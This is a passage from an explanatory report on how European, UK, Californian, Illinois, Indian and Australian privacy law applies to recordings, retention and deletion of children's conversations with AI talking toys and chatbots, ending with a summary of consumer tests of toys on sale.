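A company can also ask for too much information. The EDPB adopted a statement on age checks in 2025, which its *Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) summarises as requiring the least intrusive method possible. Some methods that COPPA allows, such as comparing a parent's face with an identity document, could therefore be excessive for a simple toy in Europe.

The bear's maker could require a card payment, which usually shows that the buyer is an adult but not that they have parental responsibility. The buyer might be an aunt giving a birthday present. An email to an address that the girl typed herself is even weaker evidence. A sensible maker would ask whoever sets up the bear to confirm that they are the child's parent or guardian, and would check more carefully before creating a voiceprint than before saving a week's questions. This is an inference from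 the regulators' emphasis on risk, and a company cannot be sure that its own regulator would accept a particular method.

The EDPB also criticised the parental controls on voice assistants as hard to use or limited, and urged companies to invest in better ones. CIPL complained that this made companies responsible for supervising children. It also asked the EDPB to acknowledge that some countries let children consent at 13, 14 or 15. In the final guidelines, the EDPB still mentions only the age of 16 and leaves the paragraph on parental controls unchanged from its draft.

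### Who is the controller when a toy uses another company's model?

The controller is responsible for the legal basis, and a processor only acts on the controller's behalf. The EDPB illustrates the difference with a bank whose customers manage their accounts through a voice assistant. The bank is the controller because it decided to offer the service and chose the assistant. The assistant's designer is a processor, even though it runs the platform and sets conditions that the bank must follow. If the designer uses the bank's data to improve its own speech recognition, it becomes a controller for that purpose.

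CIPL thought the bank example was too simple, arguing that an assistant's provider often decides for itself which data to collect, what to pass on and to whom. It cited another example, from the EDPB's own guidance on controllers, in which a travel agency sends customers' details to hotels and airlines, each of them a separate controller. The EDPB kept the bank example, but it also says that companies must work out their roles case by case.

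The bear fits the bank example better than the travel agency one. Its maker chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides to send the girl's words to the provider. The girl does not know that the provider exists. A provider that uses her words only to compose the answer is therefore most likely a processor. Its standard terms do not change that if the toy maker freely accepted them.

The provider becomes a controller if it trains its own models on the conversation. Monitoring for abuse is a borderline case, as it is under COPPA. Under the GDPR, the provider's role depends on whether it or the toy maker decides what to look for and what to keep. The two companies could also be joint controllers if they decide the purposes and methods together.

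A provider that is a controller needs its own legal basis, and it would struggle to get consent from a mother it has no contact with. If it is a controller independent of the toy maker, a request to one company does not automatically reach the other, as the EDPB points out. The mother might have the toy maker delete her daughter's conversations while the provider kept its copy. With ChatGPT the roles are simpler, because OpenAI is normally the controller for both the service and the model.

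The EDPB may settle some of these questions. On 28 January 2026 it announced that it would draft guidelines on processing children's data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children's data* (2026). As of June 2026, the guidelines were not among the documents listed at EDPB's *Children*.

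## What does the GDPR require on retention, deletion and design for children?

A company with a valid legal basis for recording a child must still limit what it collects, delete data once it has served its purpose, and build these limits into the product. The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for keeping recordings or transcripts. It gives the child, rather than the parent, the right to erasure. In the UK, a separate code covers the design of online services for under-18s.

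### A deletion date for each purpose

Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the data its purpose requires (data minimisation) and may keep data that identify someone only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). In its guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB tells companies to ask whether they need to store every recording or transcript, why they still need the audio once they have the text, and how long they need the data for each purpose. They must then tell users how long they will keep the data.

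One recording can have a different deadline for each purpose it serves. Suppose the bear's maker keeps the girl's question for 30 days so that her mother can play it back, and for a year, with the mother's consent, to improve speech recognition. After 30 days, the company should remove the recording from the mother's app and may use it only for speech recognition. If the mother withdraws her consent on day 40, no purpose remains and the company must delete the recording.

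The EDPB recommends deleting personal data as soon as the assistant has answered, unless the company has a legal basis for keeping it for a specific purpose. By default, a privacy-friendly assistant would store neither the audio nor a list of commands. The mother would therefore have to turn on a conversation log herself, from a setup screen that presents both choices equally. The maker may warn her that deleting data will make the bear work less well, but it must explain the effect in clear and measurable terms, for example that the bear will no longer greet her daughter by name. If the bear told the girl it would be sad to forget her, it would be pressing the family to keep the data, which the EDPB opposes.

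Amazon argued in its defence in the FTC's Alexa case that it kept recordings until parents deleted them. The EDPB had rejected that approach in 2021. A company that lets users delete their data must still set and enforce its own time limit for keeping it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seems more lenient. The ICO's *How long should we keep personal information for?*, part of its guidance on internet-connected products, forbids keeping data indefinitely "just in case". But it gives the example of a speaker company that trains its AI on users' queries, deletes them when the account closes, and offers optional weekly, monthly or yearly deletion. If a family kept its account for ten years and never turned on the optional deletion, that company could hold ten years of queries. The UK's code for children's services is stricter, but the example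 suggests the two regulators might judge Alexa's optional deletion differently.

COPPA and the GDPR both ban indefinite retention. COPPA requires a company to publish a retention timeframe, while the GDPR lets it state either the period or the criteria used to set it. The GDPR is stricter about using data for extra purposes, such as product improvement, because each purpose needs its own legal basis. It also protects adults, such as a parent or visitor, whose voices a talking toy records.

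#### Recordings made by mistake

The EDPB recommends that if a company's reviewers find a recording from a mistaken activation, the company immediately delete it and all associated data, and not use any of it. If reviewers found that the bear had recorded a dinner conversation by mistake, the recommendation would cover the transcript and anything the software had saved from it, such as a note that the girl's father had lost his job.

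This safeguard depends on someone noticing the mistake. Human reviewers hear only a fraction of requests, so many accidental recordings could stay in the log until the normal retention period ends. A shorter period limits the harm from these unnoticed recordings.

#### Anonymous recordings

The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so a company might try to anonymise recordings instead of deleting them. The EDPB warns that this is especially difficult with speech, because both the sound of a voice and the words can identify the speaker. If a girl told a toy her name and school, software that disguised her voice would leave both in the recording. Even with those removed, her teacher's name and a story about her twin cousins might still identify her.

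The EDPB tells companies to check that anonymising voice data makes the voice unidentifiable before they rely on it to meet the storage limit. It also doubts that anonymisation can satisfy an erasure request, though it does not rule out better techniques. Miko's promise to save transcripts "without Personal Data" would need to meet a similar standard in Europe, and deleting names alone would probably not be enough.

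### Who can have a child's words erased?

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent. One ground covers data collected through an online service offered directly to a child. Under Recital 65, people can still use this right as adults, because they may not have understood the risks when they were young. For example, a 19-year-old could ask a toy maker to erase what she told its talking bear when she was seven.

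The GDPR gives the right to deletion to the child, whereas COPPA gives it to the parent. Under the GDPR, the parent of a young child exercises the right on the child's behalf. The regulation sets no age at which children can make the request themselves, so this depends on national law. The age limits of 13 to 16 in Article 8 apply to consent to online services, not to deletion requests. Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 is mature enough to exercise data protection rights. In the rest of the UK, whether a child can exercise these rights depends on whether that child understands them.

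The girl's four-year-old brother could not make a formal request, so his mother would make one for him. A harder case is an 11-year-old who wants to erase a conversation that her mother wants to keep. If the child understands what she is asking for, her request should probably prevail, because the data are about her.

The EDPB wants deleting data to be as easy as providing it. All users, registered or not, should be able to delete their data at any time, by voice or with a self-service tool. Amazon blocks spoken deletion in children's mode, which removes the only method a child who cannot read could use alone. The bear could instead delete the latest conversation when a child asks, confirm the deletion aloud, and show the mother only that it took place.

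Deletion is more complicated on shared toys because one user's request must not interfere with another's rights. A boy should not be able to delete his sister's stories by telling their toy bear to forget everything. Without voiceprints, the bear cannot identify which child is speaking, so limiting the spoken command to the latest conversation would help protect the sister's stories and also reduce accidental deletions.

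An erasure request covers the transcript as well as the recording. The EDPB tells companies that receive one to stop using the data for every purpose the law does not exempt, and it does not accept legitimate interests as an exemption. The results of an earlier command may remain, such as a song added to a playlist by voice. A note that the girl likes dinosaurs is different if the bear's software inferred it, because she never asked for the note and it is information about her. Whether erasure must extend to a model trained on her words is disputed.

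Families can also ask a company to provide copies of the data and correct mistakes, including wrong conclusions about a child's interests or mood. The EDPB thinks a company usually cannot meet an access request by pointing to the history in its app, because that history generally shows only part of what the company holds.

### Explaining recording to a child who cannot read

Article 12 requires companies to explain their use of data in clear and plain language, especially when they address a child. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* contrasts this with COPPA, which focuses on informing parents.

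A company must inform people about their rights even if its toy has no screen. The EDPB expects it to do this when they switch on an assistant, or at the latest when the company processes the first request. If the company uses spoken notices, it should also publish them on its website, where users and regulators can check them.

The ICO's *Connected toys and devices* suggests audio messages that play automatically and a light that shows when a device is recording. A talking bear might tell a four-year-old, "When my nose is green, I send your words to the company that made me. Mum can read them." It could repeat this from time to time, because the child is likely to forget.

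Even a simple message could mislead him. According to developmental research reviewed in the framework paper, children aged two to seven often struggle to tell living beings from machines that interact with them. If the bear says "I remember what you tell me", the boy may take this as a promise of friendship and not realise that a company is storing his words. The message should therefore mention the company, and his mother still needs a separate, fuller explanation.

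### The impact assessment

The bear's maker must complete a data protection impact assessment before selling the bear. The GDPR requires one when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. The maker has to describe how it plans to use the data, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and choose measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the maker must consult the regulator before it starts using the data.

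The EDPB considers it very likely that voice assistants need a data protection impact assessment, partly because they may involve new technology, sensitive data and vulnerable people. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?*, an assessment is always mandatory for connected products offered to children. The ICO also worked with a toy manufacturer and the law firm DLA Piper on a *Sample Data protection impact assessment* for an imaginary connected toy.

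A four-year-old may tell the talking bear his address, or something frightening that happened at home, and this is more likely if the bear keeps asking follow-up questions. The maker could stop the bear from asking about names and places, filter such details out of the log, and decide in advance which employees may read a conversation that a safety filter flags. A stranger could also hack into the toy and speak to the child, and deleting old transcripts would not prevent that.

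The maker must review the assessment when the risks change, for example if it switches to a model provider that keeps prompts longer. But the GDPR does not require companies to publish these assessments, so parents may never learn which risks the maker identified and accepted.

### The UK Children's Code

The ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, contains 15 standards for online services that under-18s in the UK are likely to use. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, an official guide for businesses, lists connected toys among these services. The ICO cannot fine a company for breaching the Code alone, but takes it into account when deciding whether the company has broken data protection law.

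The Code covers more products than COPPA because it applies whether or not the company knows that a particular user is a child. The ICO says it covers smart speakers made for the general public if children are likely to use them. The Code therefore applies when a child asks her mother's speaker a question, even if the family never created a child profile.

#### Best interests and default settings

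The first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in design, an idea that comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The ICO's *Processing data through connected toys and devices* relates products such as interactive dolls and voice-activated speakers to specific rights in the convention, including privacy. A company may still seek profit, but its commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The bear's maker would struggle to justify storing years of conversations merely because they might help it design its next toy.

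Settings must also provide a high level of privacy by default. The UK government's *Child online safety* summarises related requirements: companies should collect and keep only the minimum data, and should not usually share children's data without a compelling reason. The bear should therefore arrive with any optional use of recordings for product improvement switched off. It is less clear whether its memory should also be off by default, because the maker could argue that the mother bought a toy that remembers the child.

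#### The standard on connected toys

One of the ICO's examples of a connected toy is a talking teddy bear that sends a child's speech to the company's servers to personalise its replies. The ICO's standard on connected toys does not apply to an electronic toy that stays offline and stores personal data only on the device.

A company should tell buyers before purchase that the toy is connected and uses personal data, for instance with an icon on the box. Parents should be able to read the privacy information online before buying the toy. The company remains responsible if it buys the online functions from someone else, so the bear's maker would have to make sure that its speech-recognition and model providers comply.

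The ICO expects makers to plan for several people using the same device. The default service, which a visiting friend would get, should suit all children, and regular users should be able to have profiles. A suitable default protects visitors without requiring the toy to identify them by voice.

Toys should not collect personal data while they are on stand-by, waiting for a wake word. Software can meet this requirement by checking the sound on the toy itself and then discarding it. A Curio toy in "listening mode" is actively collecting data, so under the Code it should show clearly that it is recording. Companies should also let families easily switch off collection and listening and, as far as practicable, use the toy without a connection, though a generative bear might then work only as an ordinary stuffed animal.

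#### The new duty in UK law

Since 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR has contained a specific duty to consider children in the design of online services. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added it to Article 25, on data protection by design. When a company chooses its safeguards, it must take into account:

- how it can best protect and support children who use the service;
- that children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks and their rights;
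- that children have different needs at different ages and stages of development.

The ICO's *Data protection by design and by default* applies this duty to the same services as the Code, and says that companies already conforming to the Code are likely to comply with it. The duty matters more for companies that ignore the Code, because the ICO can now rely on explicit wording in the law. But "take into account" does not require a particular result. A maker could consider spoken notices for young children and decide against them, though it would have to show the ICO how it had considered children's needs.

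The reference to different ages could affect toys that children keep for years. A four-year-old needs a spoken explanation, while a ten-year-old could read one and use her own delete button. A maker that sells the same toy for both would struggle to defend a design that only an adult can understand.

The ICO updated its guidance on children's data in May 2026 to reflect the Act, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*. According to a version of the article on Mondaq, the ICO did not consult on these updates, presumably because they clarify and reinforce existing requirements. In June, the ICO announced its final guidance on connected products in *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026). That guidance covers the full life cycle of connected consumer products, from smart speakers to fitness trackers, according to the law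 firm Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026).

### Turning the duties into engineering

The framework paper, by researchers at Carleton University in Canada, tries to turn such duties into practical controls. It combines the GDPR, COPPA and Canada's federal privacy law into seven principles: data minimisation, purpose limitation, transparency, user rights, accountability, security and meaningful consent. It then maps them to four stages in the life of a language-model application: data collection, training, operation and continuous validation.

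For each stage, the paper suggests controls from earlier research. A filter can remove or rewrite sensitive details before a child's message reaches the model. The bear's maker could use one to replace the girl's name and school with placeholders before sending her question to the model provider. Another method labels each piece of data with its permitted purposes, so that software can block any other use. The maker could use these labels to prevent engineers from training on a transcript that it kept only for her mother.

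The researchers illustrate the framework with a case study of an AI tutor for children under 13. It shows how a developer might apply the controls, but it does not measure how often a filter would miss a child's name or whether parents would understand the consent screens. They acknowledge that compliance may sometimes remain partial. A filter may miss personal details, and consent given at registration may not cover what a child reveals later.

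In its comparison of the laws, one table lists erasure as not formally required under COPPA, although the text correctly explains that parents can have their children's data deleted.

### Enforcement against talking products and chatbots

Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, two European regulators acted against My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions over the internet. In February 2017, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, banned the doll as a concealed surveillance device and advised parents to destroy it. The regulator relied on telecommunications law, so the case concerned the hidden microphone rather than consent or retention.

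In December 2017, the French data protection authority, CNIL, gave Genesis Industries, the Hong Kong manufacturer of the Cayla doll and the i-Que talking robot, two months to correct problems with the toys. CNIL had found that someone within nine metres could connect a phone to either toy by Bluetooth without a password, then listen to a child or speak through the toy. It also found that the company had not properly informed families about its use of their data. The formal notice did not impose a fine.

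Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the GDPR to Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy, citing risks to children (Insurance Journal, 2025). It later fined Luka €5 million. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* dates the fine's announcement to 10 April 2025 and lists among the breaches a failure to identify valid legal bases for several uses of data, including developing the language model.

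Luka had said that minors could not use Replika, but until 2 February 2023 it had no way to check users' ages, at registration or afterwards. Its privacy policy was also deficient, according to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*. The Garante found that the age checks Luka later introduced still had several weaknesses.

The Garante found that Luka had breached the GDPR's rules on legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and data protection by design, and ordered it to comply. It also reserved the right to investigate separately the legal bases used throughout the life of Replika's generative model, according to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *AI*. The case shows that a chatbot company cannot rely only on terms that exclude children. The decision does not set a period for keeping children's conversations, so it is less useful to the maker of a toy bear that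 openly serves them.

In February 2026, the UK's ICO announced fines over children's privacy against MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, and Reddit, which was fined £14.47 million. Mondaq's *The ICO rates the top ten most popular mobile games* refers to both cases, neither of which involved a talking product. *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, argues that the Code can already protect children from harm by AI if the ICO enforces it more strongly.

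The UK's latest AI toy investigation concerns safety rather than data protection. The government, Amazon and eBay were investigating a chatbot bunny for toddlers that gave sexualised answers, according to *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026). The bunny was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

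## What do newer state and national laws add?

COPPA protects children only until they turn 13, and families cannot sue under it. Newer laws protect teenagers too, and some restrict practices that COPPA allows once a parent has consented. California has gone furthest among the US states. From 1 January 2027, it will ban the sale of toys that contain companion chatbots. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children under 16 use their chatbots must keep the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations off for those children unless a parent turns it on.

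Governor Gavin Newsom signed both measures on 10 September 2026 as part of a package on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### California's pause on AI toys

The toy law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans anyone from making a toy that includes a companion chatbot, selling it or offering it to a retailer until 1 January 2031. It covers physical products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and sustaining a relationship across several interactions.

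A bear that greets the girl by name and asks about last week's quarrel almost certainly meets that definition. It is harder to classify a bear that forgets everything when the conversation ends. Its maker could argue that it cannot sustain a relationship. But a friendly face and voice are anthropomorphic features, and it is unclear whether the law requires a chatbot to have such features and also be able to sustain a relationship.

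Ordinary smart speakers are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that only plays songs and answers factual questions is exempt. A generative speaker that remembers a user's quarrel and later asks how it ended may not be. The toy ban would still apply to that speaker only if the company had designed, marketed or made it for children's play.

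Families may keep and use a talking bear they bought in 2026, and the ban does not require the manufacturer to delete any data. The manufacturer can also keep recording conversations through toys already in homes, subject to COPPA and California's other laws.

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's bill to ban toys with companion chatbots, wanted a pause so that safety rules could catch up, after tests found some toys giving children sexual or dangerous advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 867* (2026), lists the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association as opponents. The version it analyzed covered toys for anyone under 18. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) called the bill overly broad and warned that it would deny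 children potentially beneficial technology. The ban is also blunt as a privacy measure, because it treats a toy that deletes each conversation within seconds the same as one that stores them for years.

The ban relies on the enforcement provision of an earlier chatbot law, SB 243. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" may sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law firm Orrick describes private lawsuits as the only means of enforcement. A parent who bought a banned toy would therefore have to show an injury, and no court has yet decided whether an unwanted recording of a child is enough.

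### Memory, use and sale of chatbot conversations

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is mainly about safety. It requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and the reports must not include personal information about users.

SB 1119 deals with data more directly and protects everyone under 18. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT about his depression. SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The Assembly committee thought this definition could include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, partly because many of them can recall earlier chats.

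A company must either determine each user's age, normally from the age signals that California will require phones and computers to send, or give all users the children's protections. If it admits children under 16, it must turn off "persistent conversational memory" for them by default. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines this as using earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can turn it on, and it must stay off if the child's account isn't linked to a parent's.

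The definition has exceptions for information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, apply preferences or maintain device settings. A chatbot could probably still greet the girl by name. Whether it could remember that she likes dinosaurs depends on what counts as a preference. The legislature may have meant settings, such as simpler answers, but a company could argue that a favourite subject is a preference too.

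The law is less strict for users aged 16 and 17. A company may leave memory on by default for them if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures, for example by preventing the chatbot from returning to risky topics. A saved conversation that these users can choose to continue does not count as memory if the company does not use it to build a lasting profile. This exception applies only to that age group, which implies that reopening last week's chat does count as memory for a 15-year-old.

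Under the final law, turning memory off stops the chatbot from drawing on an old conversation, but the company may still hold the log. The June 2026 version of the bill would have made "ephemeral mode" the default and required companies to delete a child's conversation permanently within 48 hours, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final law has no such deadline.

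The company's use of that log is more restricted. It may not sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. It may use or share the information only as necessary to provide or maintain the service the child requested, protect safety and security, or comply with the law and defend legal claims, unless another part of the act authorises the use. COPPA, by contrast, lets an operator add other purposes if it discloses them and a parent agrees.

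The advertising rules are less strict. A company may not target a child with advertising based on her personal information in a chat, or on her activity across other companies' services. It may show a labelled, age-appropriate advertisement based on her age, her rough location, her device or an interest in a product that she expresses in the same session. If a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants running shoes, the company could show her an advertisement for some but could not add that interest to a profile of her.

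Families can sue over only some of these duties. A child who suffers actual harm because a company left memory on may seek damages, but a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000 and a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. If a company sells the conversation, only public prosecutors can enforce this act against it. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. *A Victory for Children*, the sponsors' press release from the California State Senate, promotes both the privacy protections and families' right to sue, but its list of violations that families can sue over also omits the limits on data use.

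Large companies will also need an independent audit by 2029, or before launch for products released after that. The auditor must examine how they follow the data limits. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include most AI toy start-ups, are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a summary of each audit.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version as too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it would burden start-ups disproportionately. Children Now and Encode supported that version but wanted it to be stronger. OpenAI backed the final law. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

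### When safety duties require monitoring

To refer a child to a crisis line at the right moment, a company needs software that checks what children say for signs of self-harm, even though SB 1119 does not order companies to scan every message. The bill's duty to intervene begins once a company determines that a threat is "credible and imminent".

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the act in most cases lets the company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This differs from CalMatters's report that companies will have to alert parents. A company may not choose to notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it does notify a parent. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent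 where practicable.

Under the June version, companies would have had to alert a linked parent by default within 12 hours when an account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, including financial harm and discrimination. To detect all of those harms, companies would have had to analyse far more of a teenager's private life than they would to detect an imminent suicide attempt.

Even the narrower duty can reduce children's privacy. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for help with a short story whose narrator wants to die. Software may mistake the fiction for a confession, and her parents may then receive an alert about a conversation she thought was private. Missing a real warning sign could be much worse than sending a false alert, so companies have a reason to make their detectors too sensitive.

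The act also sets a minimum retention period. After notifying a parent under the crisis procedure, or learning of a death or serious self-harm linked to the chatbot, a company must preserve for at least three years any conversation that indicates self-harm or a risk of it. It may not delete the child's account during that time. The record could help a family find out what happened, but it also means the company stores some of the most sensitive things a child can say.

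For a child under 13, this could conflict with COPPA, which lets a parent have the child's information deleted. A parent might ask for deletion a month after the alert, long before California's three-year retention period ends. SB 1119 does not require a company to violate federal law, so the parent's request should probably prevail. A cautious company might still hesitate to erase evidence that prosecutors or another parent could later want.

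### California's rewritten design code

AB 2246, another law in the September package, limits collection and storage as well as use. It replaces California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature modelled on the UK Children's Code. It applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, even those not made for children, but covers only "businesses" as California's general privacy law defines them, which leaves out many small companies.

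According to the text published by CalMatters, a business may not collect, share or keep personal information that it does not need for a service with which the child is "actively and knowingly engaged". That phrase could make accidental recordings unlawful. If a tablet's voice assistant turns on by mistake while a child is eating dinner, the child is not knowingly engaged with it, so the company would struggle to justify keeping the recording.

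The act also bars a business from using a child's information for a new purpose, but it allows processing necessary for safety, auditing, measurement and "system improvement". "System improvement" could cover much of what companies want to do with recordings. SB 1119 has no such exception, so a chatbot company subject to both laws would have to meet SB 1119's narrower test.

When a business lets a parent monitor a child's online activity, it must give the child an obvious signal while the parent is monitoring. COPPA has no similar requirement. If a mother reads her 12-year-old son's conversations through a chatbot's parental controls, the chatbot should make this clear to him. The rule protects some of the child's privacy from the parent, which laws based on parental consent seldom do.

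It is unclear whether any of this applies to a talking bear, because the act excludes "the delivery or use of a physical product", and talking to a toy is one way of using it. But the bear depends on speech recognition, a language model and an app that the company runs over the internet. A court could reasonably treat the stuffed animal as the excluded product and the rest as an online service. The UK Code avoids this problem by explicitly covering connected toys.

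The design code may also face another challenge in court. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued over the 2022 version on free-speech grounds. Courts blocked several of its data provisions, including the limits on profiling, unnecessary collection and reuse, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246* (2026). The new act restores those limits in different words, for example by dropping an exception for companies with a "compelling reason" to think a practice was in children's best interests. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill. The case over the 2022 version was still ongoing in June 2026.

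The table compares the four California laws.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main effect on conversation data | Start | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, chatbots | Users of any age | Keeps personal information out of reports to the state | January 2026; reports from July 2027 | Anyone it injures |
| SB 867, toys | Children under 16 | Stops sales of toys that would collect it | January 2027, until January 2031 | Anyone it injures |
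| SB 1119, chatbots | Children under 18 | Turns memory off by default for under-16s; limits use, sale and advertising | July 2027 for the data rules | Public prosecutors; harmed families for some duties |
| AB 2246, online services | Children under 18 | Limits collection, storage and reuse | January 2027 | Public prosecutors |

Newsom also signed changes that help people of any age. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that SB 923 extends the state's right to deletion, which covered information a business collected from a person, to information it collected about that person. This matters for children because much of a child's profile may come from someone else, such as a mother who types her daughter's age and interests into an app. AB 2561 forbids an app or operating system from overriding a user's privacy setting without consent, so an update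 could not start saving voice recordings again on its own. Newsom vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information, with a narrow exception for credit reporting agencies.

### Voiceprints under Illinois law

Illinois protects voiceprints more strongly than California's new laws do. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to explain in writing why it is collecting a voiceprint and how long it will keep it. The company must then get a written release from the person or an authorised representative, normally a parent for a young child. The company may never sell the voiceprint, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

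The Illinois act covers people of every age and lets them sue. If the bear's maker created voiceprints to tell the girl from her brother, it would need a release for each child under both COPPA and the Illinois act. If the software also created a voiceprint of their grandmother, only the Illinois act would protect her. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a theme park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprint, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

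Ordinary recordings and transcripts are not voiceprints, so the act does not replace COPPA's rules on them. The act also may not cover data that stay on a device. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the face and fingerprint data that customers stored on their own phones. A toy maker could make the same argument if voiceprints never left the toy.

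### Federal bills that could change the state rules

The Senate and House bills to extend COPPA to teenagers could also affect state law. COPPA already overrides state rules that are inconsistent with it. If Congress raised the age limit, companies could argue that COPPA overrides California's rules for teenagers as well. Whether they were right would depend on the wording of the final bill.

Separately, President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to draft legislation that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety. SB 1119 and the toy ban fit that exception well. The Illinois act fits it less well because it protects people of all ages, but it may fall outside the legislation anyway because it regulates biometric data rather than AI.

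### India and Australia

India sets a higher age limit than COPPA or the GDPR. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires verifiable parental consent before a company processes the personal data of anyone under 18. It also forbids tracking children, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertising at them, though the government can grant exemptions. A 17-year-old in India would need a parent's permission for a chatbot to save her conversations, whereas in London she could decide for herself. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties.

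Australia chose a code for children's services, as the UK did. A 2024 amendment to its Privacy Act requires the national privacy regulator to have a Children's Online Privacy Code in place by 10 December 2026. The code is to explain how online services likely to be used by under-18s must apply the country's existing privacy principles.

### EU rules for the toy itself

EU product law regulates toys before they go on sale. Since 1 August 2025, a regulation that supplements the Radio Equipment Directive has required toys with a radio connection, including those that use only Bluetooth, to have safeguards for any personal data they can process. The rule should keep off the market products like the Cayla doll, which let a stranger nearby connect without a password.

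These rules concern security, so they set no retention period and do not require parental consent for recordings. A manufacturer could meet them and still break the GDPR by keeping a child's conversations for years.

The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation will apply from 1 August 2030. Makers will have to include digital toys' risks to children's mental health in their safety assessments, and each toy will carry a digital product passport with information about its compliance.

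## What do products on sale collect, keep and expose?

Consumer groups have found AI toys that listen to people who are not talking to them, and a teddy bear that held conversations without anyone asking a parent for consent. Security researchers have found that strangers could access children's conversations with toys over the internet. The evidence covers few products because testers have to buy each toy, set it up and spend time talking to it.

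US PIRG Education Fund bought four toys for its 2025 report: Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12), FoloToy's Kumma bear, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Robot MINI could not stay connected to the internet, so Murray and colleagues fully tested only the other three. They examined each toy's answers, privacy features and parental controls, and read what the companies had published about data.

Common Sense Media tested Miko 3, Bondu and Grem, another plush toy from Curio, for its January 2026 assessment. Its researchers set up accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, asked the toys prepared questions and played with them freely. They used the transcripts that Grem and Bondu provide, and recorded their sessions with Miko 3, which provides none. In November 2026, US PIRG Education Fund published its tests of seven toys, again including Grok and Kumma, according to Daily Voice.

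Researchers, not children, spoke to the toys in these tests, so the results show what a toy does with speech but not how much a seven-year-old would tell it. The samples are also small. In November 2026, a coalition of child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site alone, priced from $29 to $499. But a few brands reach many families. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 units, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* (2026).

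### Recordings and photographs nobody asked for

US PIRG Education Fund found that Curio's Grok and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. It had found the same problem with Grok a year earlier, when the toy joined in its testers' conversations.

The Ropet toy also took unexpected photographs of a researcher, Daily Voice reported, even in "Minor Mode", which Ropet claims stops the toy from taking new photos. A parent who turns on Minor Mode has told the company not to photograph the child. This is the clearest case in these tests of a product contradicting its maker's privacy promise. The test shows that the camera took pictures, but not whether they stayed on the toy or were uploaded. Only uploading them would clearly count as collecting them online.

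Common Sense Media also saw toys activate by mistake. They responded to sounds that were not speech, and some could not reliably detect whether a person was talking to them or to someone else. Television, music and other children playing nearby could all cause these errors.

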